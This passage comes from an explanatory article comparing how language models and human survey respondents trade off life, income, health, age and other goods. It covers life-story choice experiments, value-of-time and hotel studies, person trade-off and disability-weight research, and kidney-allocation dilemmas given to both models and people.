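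Most of the jump from 1.45 to 2.3 comes from income, because reasoning cut the weight on income by almost a third but barely changed the weight on length of life. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the model focus on the most striking features of a story, which helps it guess the popular choice but not weigh amounts that are present in every story. Their published reasoning summaries fit this fairly well. They read like lists of pros and cons that put marriage, a hard childhood and the cause of death next to the income figure.

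Random answers shrink every weight by the same share, so they cancel out of these ratios but not out of the individual weights. People's weights shrink to about 70% of their true size and GPT-5.4's, with direct answers, to about 91%, so a model with exactly human preferences would still have weights about 0.91 / 0.70 = 1.3 times as large as people's in every row about the lives themselves. Steadier answers alone would explain GPT-5.4's 1.27 for income, but not its 1.84 for length of life. The cancellation fails if careless respondents follow a rule instead of guessing. Someone who skims the stories and picks whoever died later raises the weight on length of life without changing the weight on income, which would push up the human rate. Dropping people who rushed reduces this problem but may not remove it.

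The last row of the table shows the effect of position. People leaned slightly toward one position. GPT-5.4 leaned toward the other, about five times as strongly, when it answered directly, but it leaned the same way as people after reasoning. To prevent such a lean, the economists had tested four kinds of label for the two options in a pilot with the older GPT-4o, and they chose A and B partly because those letters produced little average bias. These labels did not prevent the lean in GPT-5.4. Even in GPT-4o, swapping the order with A and B changed the probabilities by about 28 percentage points on average when the model was close to undecided, against 11 points when it was fairly sure. The lean should not distort the rates much, because the order of the stories was random and the regression has a separate term for it, but it does matter to a user who asks the question only once.

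### One company's models disagree

The economists gave the same pairs to six other OpenAI models. The table shows each model's rates as multiples of the human rates, calculated from unrounded weights.

| Model | Correlation with a person | Value of longer life (people = 1) | Value of avoiding hardship (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 0.36 | 2.26 | 1.75 |
| o3 | 0.36 | 1.42 | 1.76 |
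| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 0.33 | 1.44 | 0.68 |
| o4-mini | 0.30 | 1.21 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | 0.28 | 1.34 |

The highest value a model places on a longer life is eight times the lowest. A model that predicts people's choices well doesn't necessarily value a longer life as much as people do. GPT-4o was among the worse predictors, but its value for length of life was the closest to people's, at 5% below. GPT-5.4 after reasoning was among the best predictors, but its value was the furthest above people's. A report that a model "agrees with people" on life-and-money choices could therefore mean either that it predicts their choices well or that its trade-off rate is close to theirs.

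The match was better for whole stories than for single features. The regression also gives each of the 28 biographies a value, in units of income, for everything that was not randomized, such as the friendships, the career and the way the person died. People's values for the stories explain 84% of the variation in GPT-5.4's values when it answers directly and 58% after it reasons. On average, a story worth 10% more income to people was worth about 10% more to GPT-5.4 when it answered directly and about 13% more after it reasoned. Neither figure differs reliably from a perfect match.

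### What people would pay for a longer life

The multiples depend on a human baseline, but the companion paper that reports it, by four of the same economists, was still an unpublished manuscript in April 2026. One number is public. According to the abstract of Amitabh Chandra's talk *Living Large or Long?* (Tinbergen Institute, 2024), the typical respondent would pay about 7% of income for a life 1% longer.

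For a household earning $60,000 a year, 7% of income is $4,200 a year, and for someone who would otherwise die at 75, living 1% longer means nine more months. Over 50 years of earning, the payments total $210,000, or $280,000 per extra year of life. This is several times the limits that health services set per QALY and a little over half the average of about $500,000 that Hammitt and Tuncel found in other surveys. The same calculation for GPT-5.4's answers gives roughly $400,000 per extra year when it answers directly and $640,000 after reasoning. These figures are rough because Chandra gave the talk in September 2024, before the survey that the model's answers were compared with.

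GPT-5.4 can't have copied the survey's detailed results, which nobody had published, although the 7% had been online since that talk.

Even for this one trade, human surveys are hard to compare. In *Shorter or poorer*, 20,000 people in seven middle- and high-income countries weighed years of life against years in poverty, and were willing to accept no more than about two years in poverty for one more year of life. Converting this into a percentage of income requires an assumption about how much income poverty takes away, and the two surveys also covered different populations. A model that took only one of the surveys could seem to value life more or less than people do, depending on which human figure a researcher compared it with. This is the second view's best argument for putting the same questions to people and to the model.

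### Travel time: a match that depends on the price list

Several researchers have compared models with people on other goods, though mostly by giving a model a questionnaire that people had answered long before. Yan and colleagues took their 13 driving routes from a US study published in 2001. GPT-4o ranked the routes in the role of a driver with a given sex, age, education, hourly wage and reason for travelling, 60 times for each combination. Its average of $7.92 per hour is within the human range, but its value of time rose less with income than people's does. It was 45% of the wage for a driver earning $15 an hour, where the human study found 14% to 26%, and 18% for a driver earning $50 an hour.

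The researchers also raised all the tolls and had GPT-4o rank the routes again. Take a woman in her twenties with a degree, on a business trip, who earns $25 an hour. Their regressions imply that GPT-4o valued an hour of her time as follows:

| Average price of an hour saved on the list | GPT-4o's value of an hour |
|---|---|
| $6.60 (original tolls) | $8 |
| $19.40 | $20 |
| $29.10 | $28 |
| $48.50 | $43 |

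The model's value of time was close to the price of time in each list. Yan and colleagues count this as a similarity to people, whose values also rise with the prices offered. But no people answered the lists with higher tolls, so nobody knows whether their values would have risen as much. Judging by this experiment, the agreement at $7.92 depends largely on the tolls of 2001. A matched survey should therefore give at least two price lists to both people and the model, and compare how much their values change.

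### Hotel rooms: the same features in different words

Reusens and colleagues based their hotel rooms on a 2015 study of what guests would pay at a medium-sized Hong Kong hotel. In each of the 240 questions, the model chose between two rooms for a user who had left all decisions to it. Each room had seven features, including the view, the floor and the price.

| Feature (HK$ per night) | Guests, 2015 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
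|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 264 | 116 | 511 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 849 | 1,349 | 1,874 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 439 | 712 | 1,616 |

The models undervalued the view and overvalued the club by a factor of two to four. Part of the gap comes from how the two were described. The club's description mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, and when the researchers cut that clause, the club's value fell by about half in all three models. When they added a passage about famous people's boats and sunsets to the description of the harbour view, the view's value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. Nobody tested the changed descriptions on guests, whose valuations might also have shifted.

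Telling the model about the user changed the figures far more. When the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's choices implied a price of HK$92,562 a night for club access, against HK$513 for real business travellers. The estimate is calculated by dividing by the weight given to price, which was almost zero when the user paid nothing, so the result is too large to be a realistic valuation. The question is also a poor match for the human one, since the 2015 study did not tell guests to ignore the bill.

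### Discomfort: prices with no human sample

Cedro and colleagues put questions about discomfort to six models but not to people. The models' prices for a five-kilometre walk ranged from €1.64 with Llama 3.3 70B to €22.25 with GPT-4o. Their prices for an hour's delay to a meal, when the user has no food at home, ranged from under €0.10 with Mixtral 8x22B to €52.47 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers describe some of the models as greedy, but the low prices aren't necessarily absurd. Some people would walk five kilometres on a free afternoon for €2, and we can't tell how many without a human sample.

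Most of the six models sometimes refused money offered for no inconvenience at all, such as a payment for waiting zero minutes, and one explained that the offer looked suspicious. Psychologists have found that people turn down free money for similar reasons. A researcher who had only the models' answers could easily have listed this as a defect peculiar to machines.

Other results seem less likely to have a human explanation. Llama's price for an hour's wait was €0.96 in English and €6.14 in French, and in Chinese it refused every sum up to €1,000. A matched survey in all three languages would show how much French and Chinese speakers differ from English speakers, though I doubt they differ by anywhere near a factor of a thousand.

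### Cancer treatment: predicting one patient at a time

Predicting one person's choices is a harder test. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, started from a discrete choice experiment in which people with a history of cancer chose between treatments. The treatments differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. The researchers used the real answers to generate 50 synthetic patients, each with 48 choices. GPT-4 received 28 of each patient's choices and predicted the other 20.

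GPT-4 got 70.5% right, where guessing would get 50%. Cheng and colleagues call this comparable to the accuracy of surrogate decision makers, the relatives and others who decide for patients who can't. In a separate experiment on the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53% with five of the patient's own choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Predictions were better when the two treatments differed more, so the errors were concentrated in the close calls, which determine the switch point. Because accuracy is not a trade-off rate, GPT-4 could have answered seven in ten questions correctly and still have put the wrong value on a year of survival.

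### The Global Preference Survey, rerun with models

The largest comparison, *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, covers 74 countries. It reran the Global Preference Survey with eight models in place of about 70,000 of the original respondents. Each prompt gave the person's demographic details and location, and used the local language. The survey, which Falk, Becker and colleagues (2015) describe in *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences*, measured willingness to take risks, patience, altruism, trust, and the tendencies to return favours and to punish unfairness.

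The models' answers modestly matched those of individuals. They reproduced many of the differences by age, gender and cognitive ability, but the match got worse as the researchers grouped people together, and it was weak for differences between countries. This is surprising because averaging normally removes noise and improves agreement, as it did with the 28 life stories. One explanation is that the life-stories respondents were all American, and a model can predict the average American's preferences well without accurately predicting how Kenyans differ from Koreans. In line with this, the match was better for countries with more developed economies and better digital infrastructure.

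The human data have faults too, because the survey's questions are mostly hypothetical. Falk's team had checked them against choices for real money, and Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues repeated that check in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, with almost 2,000 people in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Many of the questions did predict behaviour, but the strength of the link varied and was not always large. A model that matched the survey perfectly would therefore match people's answers, which only partly predict what they do.

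### Prediction of people, or the model's own values?

Critics of the second view can accept all the agreement above and still deny that it is evidence about the model's values. GPT-5.4 chose between lives after being told to be an adult American, so it may have been predicting Americans' answers. A model that predicts how much income Americans would give up for an extra year of life may weigh money and life quite differently when it runs a hospital's budget.

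Abdel Haq and colleagues propose a "revelation conjecture": when the prompt tells a model to answer as a person, its choices carry statistical information about people's choices. The conjecture doesn't require the model to understand anything or to have preferences of its own. They want to use models to test questionnaires cheaply, to sharpen estimates from small samples, and perhaps to study people who left writing behind but can't take a survey, such as earlier generations. They concede that they can't yet tell whether the model has picked up people's preferences or biases that look like preferences. For these uses, a gap of 45% is a prediction error, to be reduced with a better prompt or a better model.

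The hotel and discomfort experiments are closer to what the critics want, since the model decides for a user without playing a person, but they lack a matched human sample. The missing experiment would use the life-story pairs and change only the first line of the prompt, so that the same model answers as an American, with no role, and on behalf of a user. If the value of a longer life stayed at about 1.45 times the human figure in all three cases, the instruction to play a person would matter little and the critics' point would be much weaker.

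A defender of the second view can also reply that an adviser on someone's own life mostly needs to predict what that person would want. But then the average American is the wrong target, because one person in five truly prefers the other life in a typical pair. The economists gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then added their answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, risk and long life. The model's choices changed, but their correlation with the respondents' choices hardly did. With all the information, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered directly and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it used reasoning. GPT-4 did improve when it saw more of a cancer patient's own earlier choices. The two tasks are different, but together the results suggest that a person's past choices help a model more than a description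 of the person does.

Respondents to the life-story survey made choices only about their own lives, whereas a model that allocates treatment, like those that researchers have compared with a panel of physicians, chooses between strangers.

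## The third view: compare with how people trade off other people

A person might gladly give up ten years of life to avoid spending the rest in a wheelchair, and still be appalled if an ambulance drove past a wheelchair user to reach someone who can walk. On the third view, choices about whom to help are social choices, so the right human data come from questions in which respondents choose between other people, with none of their own health or money at stake. This rules out VSLs, TTOs and the life-story survey. Most of the dilemmas with varying numbers that researchers give language models meet this condition, because the model chooses between groups of strangers and gives up nothing itself.

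Erik Nord, of Norway's National Institute of Public Health, made this case for health care in the early 1990s. A total of QALYs can mean two things, as Nord, Richardson and Macarounas-Kirchmann (1992) point out in *Social Evaluation of Health Care Versus Personal Evaluation of Health States*. It can measure how much healthy life a programme produces, or how much society values the programme. Health services assume the second meaning whenever they fund the treatments with the most QALYs per pound first, yet the weights usually come from people who imagined being ill themselves. The three researchers propose a check: work out what the weights imply about numbers of patients, then ask people whether they agree. If state A has a weight of v_A and the worse state B a weight of v_B, curing one person in B should be as good as curing

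N = (1 − v_B) / (1 − v_A)

people in A. In an earlier Norwegian test, the median respondent placed one condition at 15 on a scale from 0 to 100 and a milder one at 75, so N was 0.85 / 0.25 = 3.4. When Nord asked for the number directly, the median was 100. For a condition placed at 85, the scale implied 5.7 and the median answer was above 10,000.

The US state of Oregon ran into this gap in 1990, when it ranked treatments for its public insurance programme by cost-effectiveness. The draft list put some life-saving procedures below tooth capping and headache treatment. Oregon had used a version of a scale that gives a stuffy nose a weight of 0.83, so relieving six stuffy noses counts as much as saving a life. The weights came from people who had rated a single day with each symptom and had not been asked about priorities. Schneider objects that the surveys behind today's national health weights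 don't ask people how to share out treatment either.

### From "equivalence of numbers" to the global burden of disease

Researchers had asked such questions since 1973 under the name "equivalence of numbers", and Nord renamed the method the person trade-off. Nord and colleagues asked people in Norway and Australia to imagine being members of Parliament choosing between two equally costly hospital units. One unit would save ten people a year from dying and return them to full health. The other would cure people of a chronic illness, and respondents said how many people it would have to cure for the two units to be equally valuable. Each respondent considered one illness.

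| Chronic illness | Cures as good as ten lives, Norway (median) | Australia (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Needs crutches, strong pain, anxious, unable to work or enjoy leisure | 100 | 20 |
| The same, but walks normally | 30 | 26 |
| Needs crutches, light pain at times, unable to work | 110 | 85 |
| Uses a wheelchair, pain most of the time, unable to work | 50 | 40 |

The two countries agree fairly well in the last three rows. Norway's 100 in the first row makes no sense. Someone in that row needs crutches on top of everything in the second row and is therefore worse off, so it should take fewer cures than in the second row to match ten lives. Only 32 Norwegians answered that question, and in each country just over a quarter of the people who received a questionnaire returned a usable answer.

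The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how many years of healthy life the world loses to each disease, then adopted the method. Its 1996 revision took its disability weights from small groups of health professionals who answered person trade-off questions. They did the full exercise for 22 conditions. *The burden of disease and injury in the United States 1996* describes a US rerun with 35 volunteers, many from health agencies and charities.

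The professionals answered two questions about each condition. With a disability weight w for, say, blindness, the questions work like this:

- Prolonging the lives of 100 healthy people is as good as prolonging the lives of how many blind people? If the answer is N₁, then 100 = N₁ × (1 − w).
- Prolonging the lives of 100 healthy people is as good as curing how many blind people? If the answer is N₂, then 100 = N₂ × w.

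Both answers had to give the same w. If w is 0.6, roughly the early weight for blindness, N₁ is 250 and N₂ is 167. A panellist who thinks a blind person's life counts as much as anyone's would answer 100 to the first question, which makes w zero and curing blindness worth nothing. To give the cure any value, the panellist had to value blind people's lives less than other people's.

Arnesen and Nord (1999) objected in *The value of DALY life* that the consistency rule forced people into answers that violated their ethical beliefs. (A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is one lost year of healthy life.) Marie-Louise Essink-Bot and colleagues, who ran a European project on disability weights, replied that the weights describe how severe a condition is, not what a disabled person's life is worth, and that without them preventing disability would count for nothing. But they accepted that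 the two questions are different and need not give the same value. Christopher Murray, who led the global study, had defended the rule by reporting that groups consistently preferred, after deliberation, to extend healthy lives. By 1999 he and his colleagues had proposed a new approach.

Since its 2010 edition, the study has described two people with different limitations to members of the public and asked which of them is healthier, as Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*. Previously, professionals had to choose whose life to prolong. The weights now measure how healthy the public thinks someone with a condition is, not how much good it does to help that person. They are the easiest human numbers to look up, but a model choosing between patients is answering a different question.

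Asking who is healthier ranks conditions but doesn't show how far each is from death. To measure this, the global study added "population health equivalence" questions, which compare fatal with non-fatal outcomes and closely resemble person trade-offs. The European study *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* also used them. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, a later Dutch study, left them out because online answers to them had been poor, and used the global weights to link its results to death.

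Changing the question changed some weights substantially. According to the Peter Watson Memorial Lecture, *Vision for the World*, the weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to 0.195 because many respondents considered blind people perfectly healthy apart from their sight. The World Health Organization later set it at 0.338. With these weights, one life equals about 1.7, 5.1 and 3.0 cures of blindness, respectively.

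### Trading people against trading time

Damschroder and colleagues tested whether people answer differently about others. They recruited people around a small city in the American Midwest, at places such as a laundromat, an airport and a veterans' hospital, and randomly assigned them to three kinds of interview. The analysis covers 64 of them. Each did a TTO about two imaginary friends and then PTOs in the role of an expert panel member, thinking aloud. The interviewer worked out which PTO answer the TTO implied and later showed the respondent both.

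| Question: how many are as good as 100? | Median implied by the TTO | Median PTO answer |
|---|---|---|
| Saving people with paraplegia, against saving 100 healthy people | 130 | 100 |
| Preventing paraplegia, against saving 100 healthy people | 176 | 135 |
| Curing moderate leg pain, against curing 100 people of severe breathlessness | 323 | 650 |

The gap is statistically significant only in the first row, where respondents had to decide whose life to save. In that row, 91% gave equal numbers in the PTO, while only 25% of the TTO answers implied equality. Two-thirds of respondents raised equality, discrimination or the claims of the worse off during the PTO, and one person in 22 did so during the TTO. When shown the mismatch, about six in ten said the TTO and the PTO were different questions. One woman said the TTO had been about how an illness would affect her, while the PTO was about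 the two groups as people: "And as people, I value them equally."

The thinking aloud strongly supports Nord's distinction, since the same respondents gave different answers for reasons they could explain. It also limits the third view, because when people chose which illness to cure, they reasoned much as they had when trading off time. Answers about one's own health may therefore be an adequate guide to those choices. With 20 to 22 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

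The medians also reproduce the conflict that Arnesen and Nord complained of, even though no rule forced it. Valuing saving people with and without paraplegia equally implies a disability weight of 0, but treating 135 prevented cases of paraplegia as equal to 100 lives saved implies a weight of 100 / 135 = 0.74.

### Severity

People also give extra priority to those who are worst off. *Severity as an independent determinant of the Social Value* (Richardson, McKie and colleagues, 2007) reviews the evidence. In 1997, Richardson told 78 Melbourne students that two groups of patients valued their treatments equally and would pay $30,000 or give up a year of life for treatment. The groups differed only in how ill they were beforehand. Of the students, 57% gave priority to the sicker patients, 16% to the less sick, and the rest to neither. The median student considered treating 200 of the less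 sick patients as good as treating 100 of the sicker ones.

Some people would even accept a smaller total benefit. Nord asked 150 Norwegian politicians to choose between severely ill patients whom treatment would help a little and moderately ill patients whom it would help considerably. Of the politicians, 38% gave priority to the severely ill, 45% split the money evenly, and 11% chose the larger benefit.

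Answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Peter Ubel and colleagues put Nord's question to 479 prospective jurors in the United States, and 26% favoured the severely ill, 9% the moderately ill and 64% an even split. When the researchers reminded people how much each group would improve, only 6% favoured the severely ill and 21% the moderately ill. Without the option of an even split, only a small majority chose the severely ill. Some of the support for severity may therefore be reluctance to choose.

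Richardson and colleagues also tried to put a number on the effect, with TTO and PTO interviews in Melbourne in 2004. Their preferred regression gives

social value = (health gain)^0.47 × (severity before treatment)^0.46

where both quantities run from 0 to 1 and come from TTO answers. A gain of 0.2 has a social value of 0.22 for someone whose health was only 0.2 below full, and 0.47 for someone who would otherwise have died, about twice as much. But that regression uses 237 of the 819 observations, after the researchers removed people whose answers looked implausible. A simpler regression on all the answers has an exponent of 0.12 on severity, and the factor of two shrinks to 1.2.

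### Age

Some of the steepest human trade-off rates involve age. Maureen Cropper and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 American households and reported in 1994 that the median respondent considered saving one 20-year-old as good as saving seven 60-year-olds. In Sweden, Magnus Johannesson and Per-Olov Johansson reported in 1997 that one 30-year-old counted as much as five 50-year-olds or about 35 people aged 70.

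Remaining life expectancy explains only part of this 7-to-1 ratio. At the time, an American aged 20 could expect about 57 more years and one aged 60 about 21, a ratio of 2.7. The older person's life counts 1/7 as much as the younger person's (0.14) but contains 21/57 as many years (0.37). Each of the older person's years therefore has an age weight of 0.14 / 0.37, or about 0.4, relative to one of the younger person's.

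The early burden-of-disease studies used an age formula instead. Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, valued a year lived at age x in proportion to

x × e^(−0.04x)

which peaks at 25, on the reasoning that children and old people depend on adults in between. A year at 25 counts a little over twice as much as a year at 5 or at 70. Adding up the weights over the remaining years makes the 20-year-old worth about 4.4 times the 60-year-old, which is nearer to the American answer but still short of it. The global study dropped age weights in its 2010 edition.

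### Large gains for a few or small gains for many

QALY arithmetic values ten extra years for one person the same as one extra year for each of ten people. Fang, Su and Wu (2025), in *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, tested whether 500 Chinese adults agree. All the patients were 20 years old. Programme A always produced 100 years of life in total, but the number of people sharing them varied. Programme B gave each patient ten years, and respondents narrowed down how many patients B would have to treat to be as good as A. Anyone who cared only about the total would always answer 10.

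| Programme A | Mean number of patients in B judged equal | Prefer small gains for many | Prefer large gains for few |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people gain 1 year | 38.0 | 89% | 7% |
| 50 people gain 2 years | 17.4 | 63% | 24% |
| 20 people gain 5 years | 9.4 | 34% | 37% |
| 5 people gain 20 years | 32.2 | 4% | 78% |
| 2 people gain 50 years | 37.7 | 17% | 75% |

The last row means that respondents judged two people gaining 50 years each to be as good as about 38 people gaining ten years each, although the larger group gains nearly four times as many years in total. Fang and colleagues conclude from a curve fitted to the answers that people prefer to spread gains smaller than 4.6 years across more people and to concentrate larger gains on fewer. The order of the questions made no difference. When half the respondents repeated the survey two weeks later, their answers about small gains were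 stable, but their answers about gains of 20 and 50 years were much less so.

A more serious problem is the range of numbers on offer, which stopped at 100 patients in the first task, 50 in the second, 20 in the third and 200 in the last two. Someone with no opinion who picked the middle of each range would answer 50, 25, 10, 100 and 100, and would seem to favour spreading small gains and concentrating large ones, exactly as the sample did. Fang and colleagues recognise that the range influenced the answers but argue that the pattern survives, because they only compare each answer with 10. That defence fails if the ranges put the middle answer above 10. Their fitted curve may be another sign of this problem, since it values a year of life least when it comes in a gain of about ten years, the size of gain that every task used for comparison.

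Earlier studies in Norway, Spain, Britain and Denmark found the opposite shift. People preferred to concentrate very small gains on fewer people and to spread larger ones, with the switch occurring at thresholds from six months to nine years. Fang and colleagues suggest that both patterns could be real if people dismiss trivial gains and are also impressed by very large ones. Nobody has yet tested the whole range of gains in one survey.

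### Refusals, huge numbers and chains

Some people refuse to trade at all. Damschroder and colleagues excluded one participant who called the questions disgusting and said, "it's like, which child do you love more". A quarter of those who compared breathlessness with leg pain said that no number of leg-pain cures would be enough, and one of them said this even of six billion cures. Depending on the illness and the country, 8% to 36% of respondents in the Norwegian and Australian survey said that ten cures were as good as ten lives saved, while 8% to 42% said that it would take a thousand cures or more to match ten lives.

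These answers are hard to interpret. Someone who answers 1:1 may believe that people are equal or may want to avoid the question. Someone who answers 1,000 may have considered the figure carefully or may just mean "a lot". Interviewers in the 2004 Melbourne survey reported that some people lost their sense of scale above 100. Fang and colleagues' online form didn't let people refuse to answer, so they had to drop 68 people who chose the end of a range, without knowing whether those people meant it.

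When some answers are extreme, the result also depends heavily on which average is used. Suppose three people say that 10, 100 and 1,000 cures are as good as ten lives. The median of 100 gives a disability weight of 0.1, and the mean of 370 gives 0.027. Converting each answer to a weight first and then averaging gives 0.37, almost 14 times as high as 0.027. Nord and colleagues use the median because very high numbers have no exact meaning, and because a majority would oppose any figure above or below it. A comparison with a model's switch point should use the median too, since the switch point is also a halfway mark.

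Answers should also be consistent when researchers multiply them along a chain. In Norway, one life was worth 3 cures of a condition with strong pain, anxiety and inability to work, and one cure of a nearly identical condition was worth 100 cures of moderate pain. So one life should be worth 300 cures of moderate pain. When Spanish students compared saving a life directly with curing a state of moderate pain and slight difficulty in washing or dressing, their answers implied 67 to 125 cures. The different samples and conditions may account for some of the gap, but an error in any one rate also carries through the multiplication. Answers can also fail to add up. Restoring 100 dying people to full health should be worth the same as saving them with paraplegia and then curing it, but in the study by Damschroder and colleagues, the median answers were 100 lives for the first step and 74 for the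 second, a total of 174.

*QALYs, Person Trade-Offs, and the Pareto Principle* raises a related objection that health measures built on person trade-off scores generally violate the principle that if everyone affected prefers an outcome, that outcome is better. A planner who gives years with paraplegia the same weight as healthy years would rank 50 years with paraplegia above 45 in full health. But in the time trade-off, the median respondent thought that about 38 healthy years were as good as 50 with paraplegia, so the patients themselves would choose the 45.

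Defenders have a good reply to much of this. The contradictions arise when researchers combine several moral judgements into one weight per condition. People can consistently believe that a disabled person's life deserves saving as much as anyone's and that curing the disability is worth a lot. Anyone comparing a model with people can avoid the problem by using the human answer to the same kind of question, without first converting it into a weight. This does not solve the problems with huge numbers or with answers that depend on the range of options offered. Richardson and colleagues also caution that a population's preferences do not settle what is ethically acceptable.

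### How firm the human numbers are

For some choices, it is clear which group people favour. When two groups would benefit equally, people favour the sicker one, and in both age surveys they favoured the young. When the sicker group would benefit much less, reminding Ubel's jurors of this was enough to reverse the balance of their preferences. It is unclear which way people lean when they weigh large gains against small ones.

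Human data comparing saving lives with curing illness support only order-of-magnitude estimates. Nord's rule of thumb is that saving a life is about 3 to 6 times as good as curing a severe condition, 10 to 15 times as good as curing a considerable one, such as needing crutches and being unable to work, and 50 to 200 times as good as curing a moderate one. The last range is so wide that an exact rate would mean little.

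The most nearly exact rate in the human data is 1:1, for saving people with paraplegia versus people without it. Several other studies have found medians at or near 1:1, although Damschroder and colleagues note that answers to a similar question varied widely across five European countries. A model that treats 80 cures of a moderate condition as equal to one life is within the human range, while one that puts the number at five or 10,000 is outside it. A model that treats saving 130 people with paraplegia as equal to saving 100 without it matches the rate the American respondents implied when they traded years of life, but differs from nine in ten of them on whom to save.

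## Models and people choosing between patients, and between people and animals

No published study seems to have given a current language model a person trade-off questionnaire, which would allow a direct comparison with these human answers. In the closest experiments, models choose between patients, or between people and animals, and most of these experiments compare the models' choices with those of human respondents.

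Most of these studies put one patient against one other, which shows whom the chooser favours but not by how much. Someone who gives a kidney to a 30-year-old instead of a 70-year-old might still do so if the alternative were saving three 70-year-olds, or she might use age only to break a tie and switch as soon as there were two. Measuring a trade-off rate requires varying the numbers until the choice changes.

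### Who gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models three sets of dilemmas that other researchers had put to people. In each, two patients need a transplant and only one kidney is available.

The simplest set has 14 pairs of patients, who differ in age, in how much they drank before diagnosis and in how many family members depend on them. Each model answered it 60 times. Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. People also favoured patients with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured those with fewer. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models favoured patients with more dependents when the patients differed only in that respect, but not when age and drinking differed too.

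Another set uses eight imaginary patients, who cover every combination of young or old (30 or 70), light or heavy drinker (one drink a month or five a day), and healthy or with skin cancer in remission. A group of 289 people judged the 28 possible pairs, as did each model in 30 runs. Dickerson and colleagues ranked the patients by win rate, the share of a patient's seven pairings in which that patient was chosen. Every model agreed with people about the top two patients and the bottom two. For the four in between, people generally ranked by age first, and many models ranked by drinking first.

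Some models always decided by a single feature. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. People made exceptions, for example by choosing an older patient over a young heavy drinker who had had cancer. Economists call the models' kind of ranking lexicographic, because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A model that puts age first in this way has no trade-off rate between age and health, because no difference in health can make up for a difference in age.

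The other models may have a trade-off rate, but this design can't measure it because each feature has only two levels. Choosing the young heavy drinker over the old light drinker shows only that a 40-year age difference outweighs the difference between one drink a month and five a day. The set of 14 pairs has four ages, so a larger set like it could show how many years of age offset one dependent. Dickerson and colleagues compared rankings and shares of choices instead, and said that exact utilities would be hard to infer.

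The last set separates easy cases from contested ones. In the easy cases, one patient is better on every count, and typically more than 90% of the 150 human respondents chose that patient, as did the models. In the contested cases, each patient has some advantages, and most models often chose the patient most people had not chosen. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life gained and the hours a patient would work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity. The models also often treated a record of serious crimes as decisive, whereas people would let having young children or drinking less outweigh it.

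A model whose priorities are quite unlike people's would therefore still show high agreement with them on a test made up of easy pairs. The contested pairs matter most for estimating a trade-off rate because they are the ones near a switch point.

Training can change the models' priorities. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller open-weight models on 3,960 choices by 132 people, then had them predict those people's remaining choices. Qwen 3 14B improved from 58% correct to 77%, about as good as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The respondents in all three sets came mostly from Western, educated and rich populations, so a model trained this way would learn priorities that other people may not share.

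### Drawing lots

When Dickerson and colleagues repeated the 14 pairs with the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly and models almost never did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. Training on human choices got the smaller models to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped.

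*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a follow-up by three of the same four researchers, seems to show the reverse. It tested 12 newer models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, on scenarios from a 2024 study by Chan and colleagues, which also supplied the human answers. Respondents could give a kidney to patient A, give it to patient B, who has damaged their own health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs, or decide at random. Patient A has not damaged their health in this way.

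About 68% of people gave the kidney to A, 3% gave it to B, and the rest left it to chance. Models chose A 9% of the time with reasoning and 25% without it, and otherwise almost always decided at random. Models and people held B about equally responsible for the behaviour, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But models thought it more unfair to decide on that basis, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people.

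Hosseini and colleagues found that the wording did not explain the reversal, since the models still chose chance when the option read "flip a coin". They attribute the reversal to differences in how the patients were described. In the follow-up, A and B are otherwise identical and the behaviour does not affect their medical outlook, so they differ only in blame. In the earlier pairs, a model could take heavy drinking as a sign that the transplant would do less good. Models may therefore be willing to rank patients by how much they will benefit, but not by how much they are to blame. The two experiments also used different models, which could explain part of the reversal.

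A model that draws lots between A and B is valuing them equally, at an exchange rate of 1:1, unless it is only avoiding the question. The human figure of 68% can't be converted into an exchange rate, because those respondents might save one A over five Bs, or might use blame only as a tie-breaker and save two Bs over one A. Asking them to choose between one A and two Bs would have distinguished these possibilities.

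The models without reasoning chose A in 37% of cases when B had known about the risk, but in only 13% when B had no way of learning about it. People's answers hardly changed.

### How VALUEPRISM turns choices into weights

Most clinical decisions concern one patient rather than a choice between two. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations for a patient. One is whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. Twelve models, in the role of an experienced physician, answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 US physicians answered each one once. The researchers call the method VALUEPRISM.

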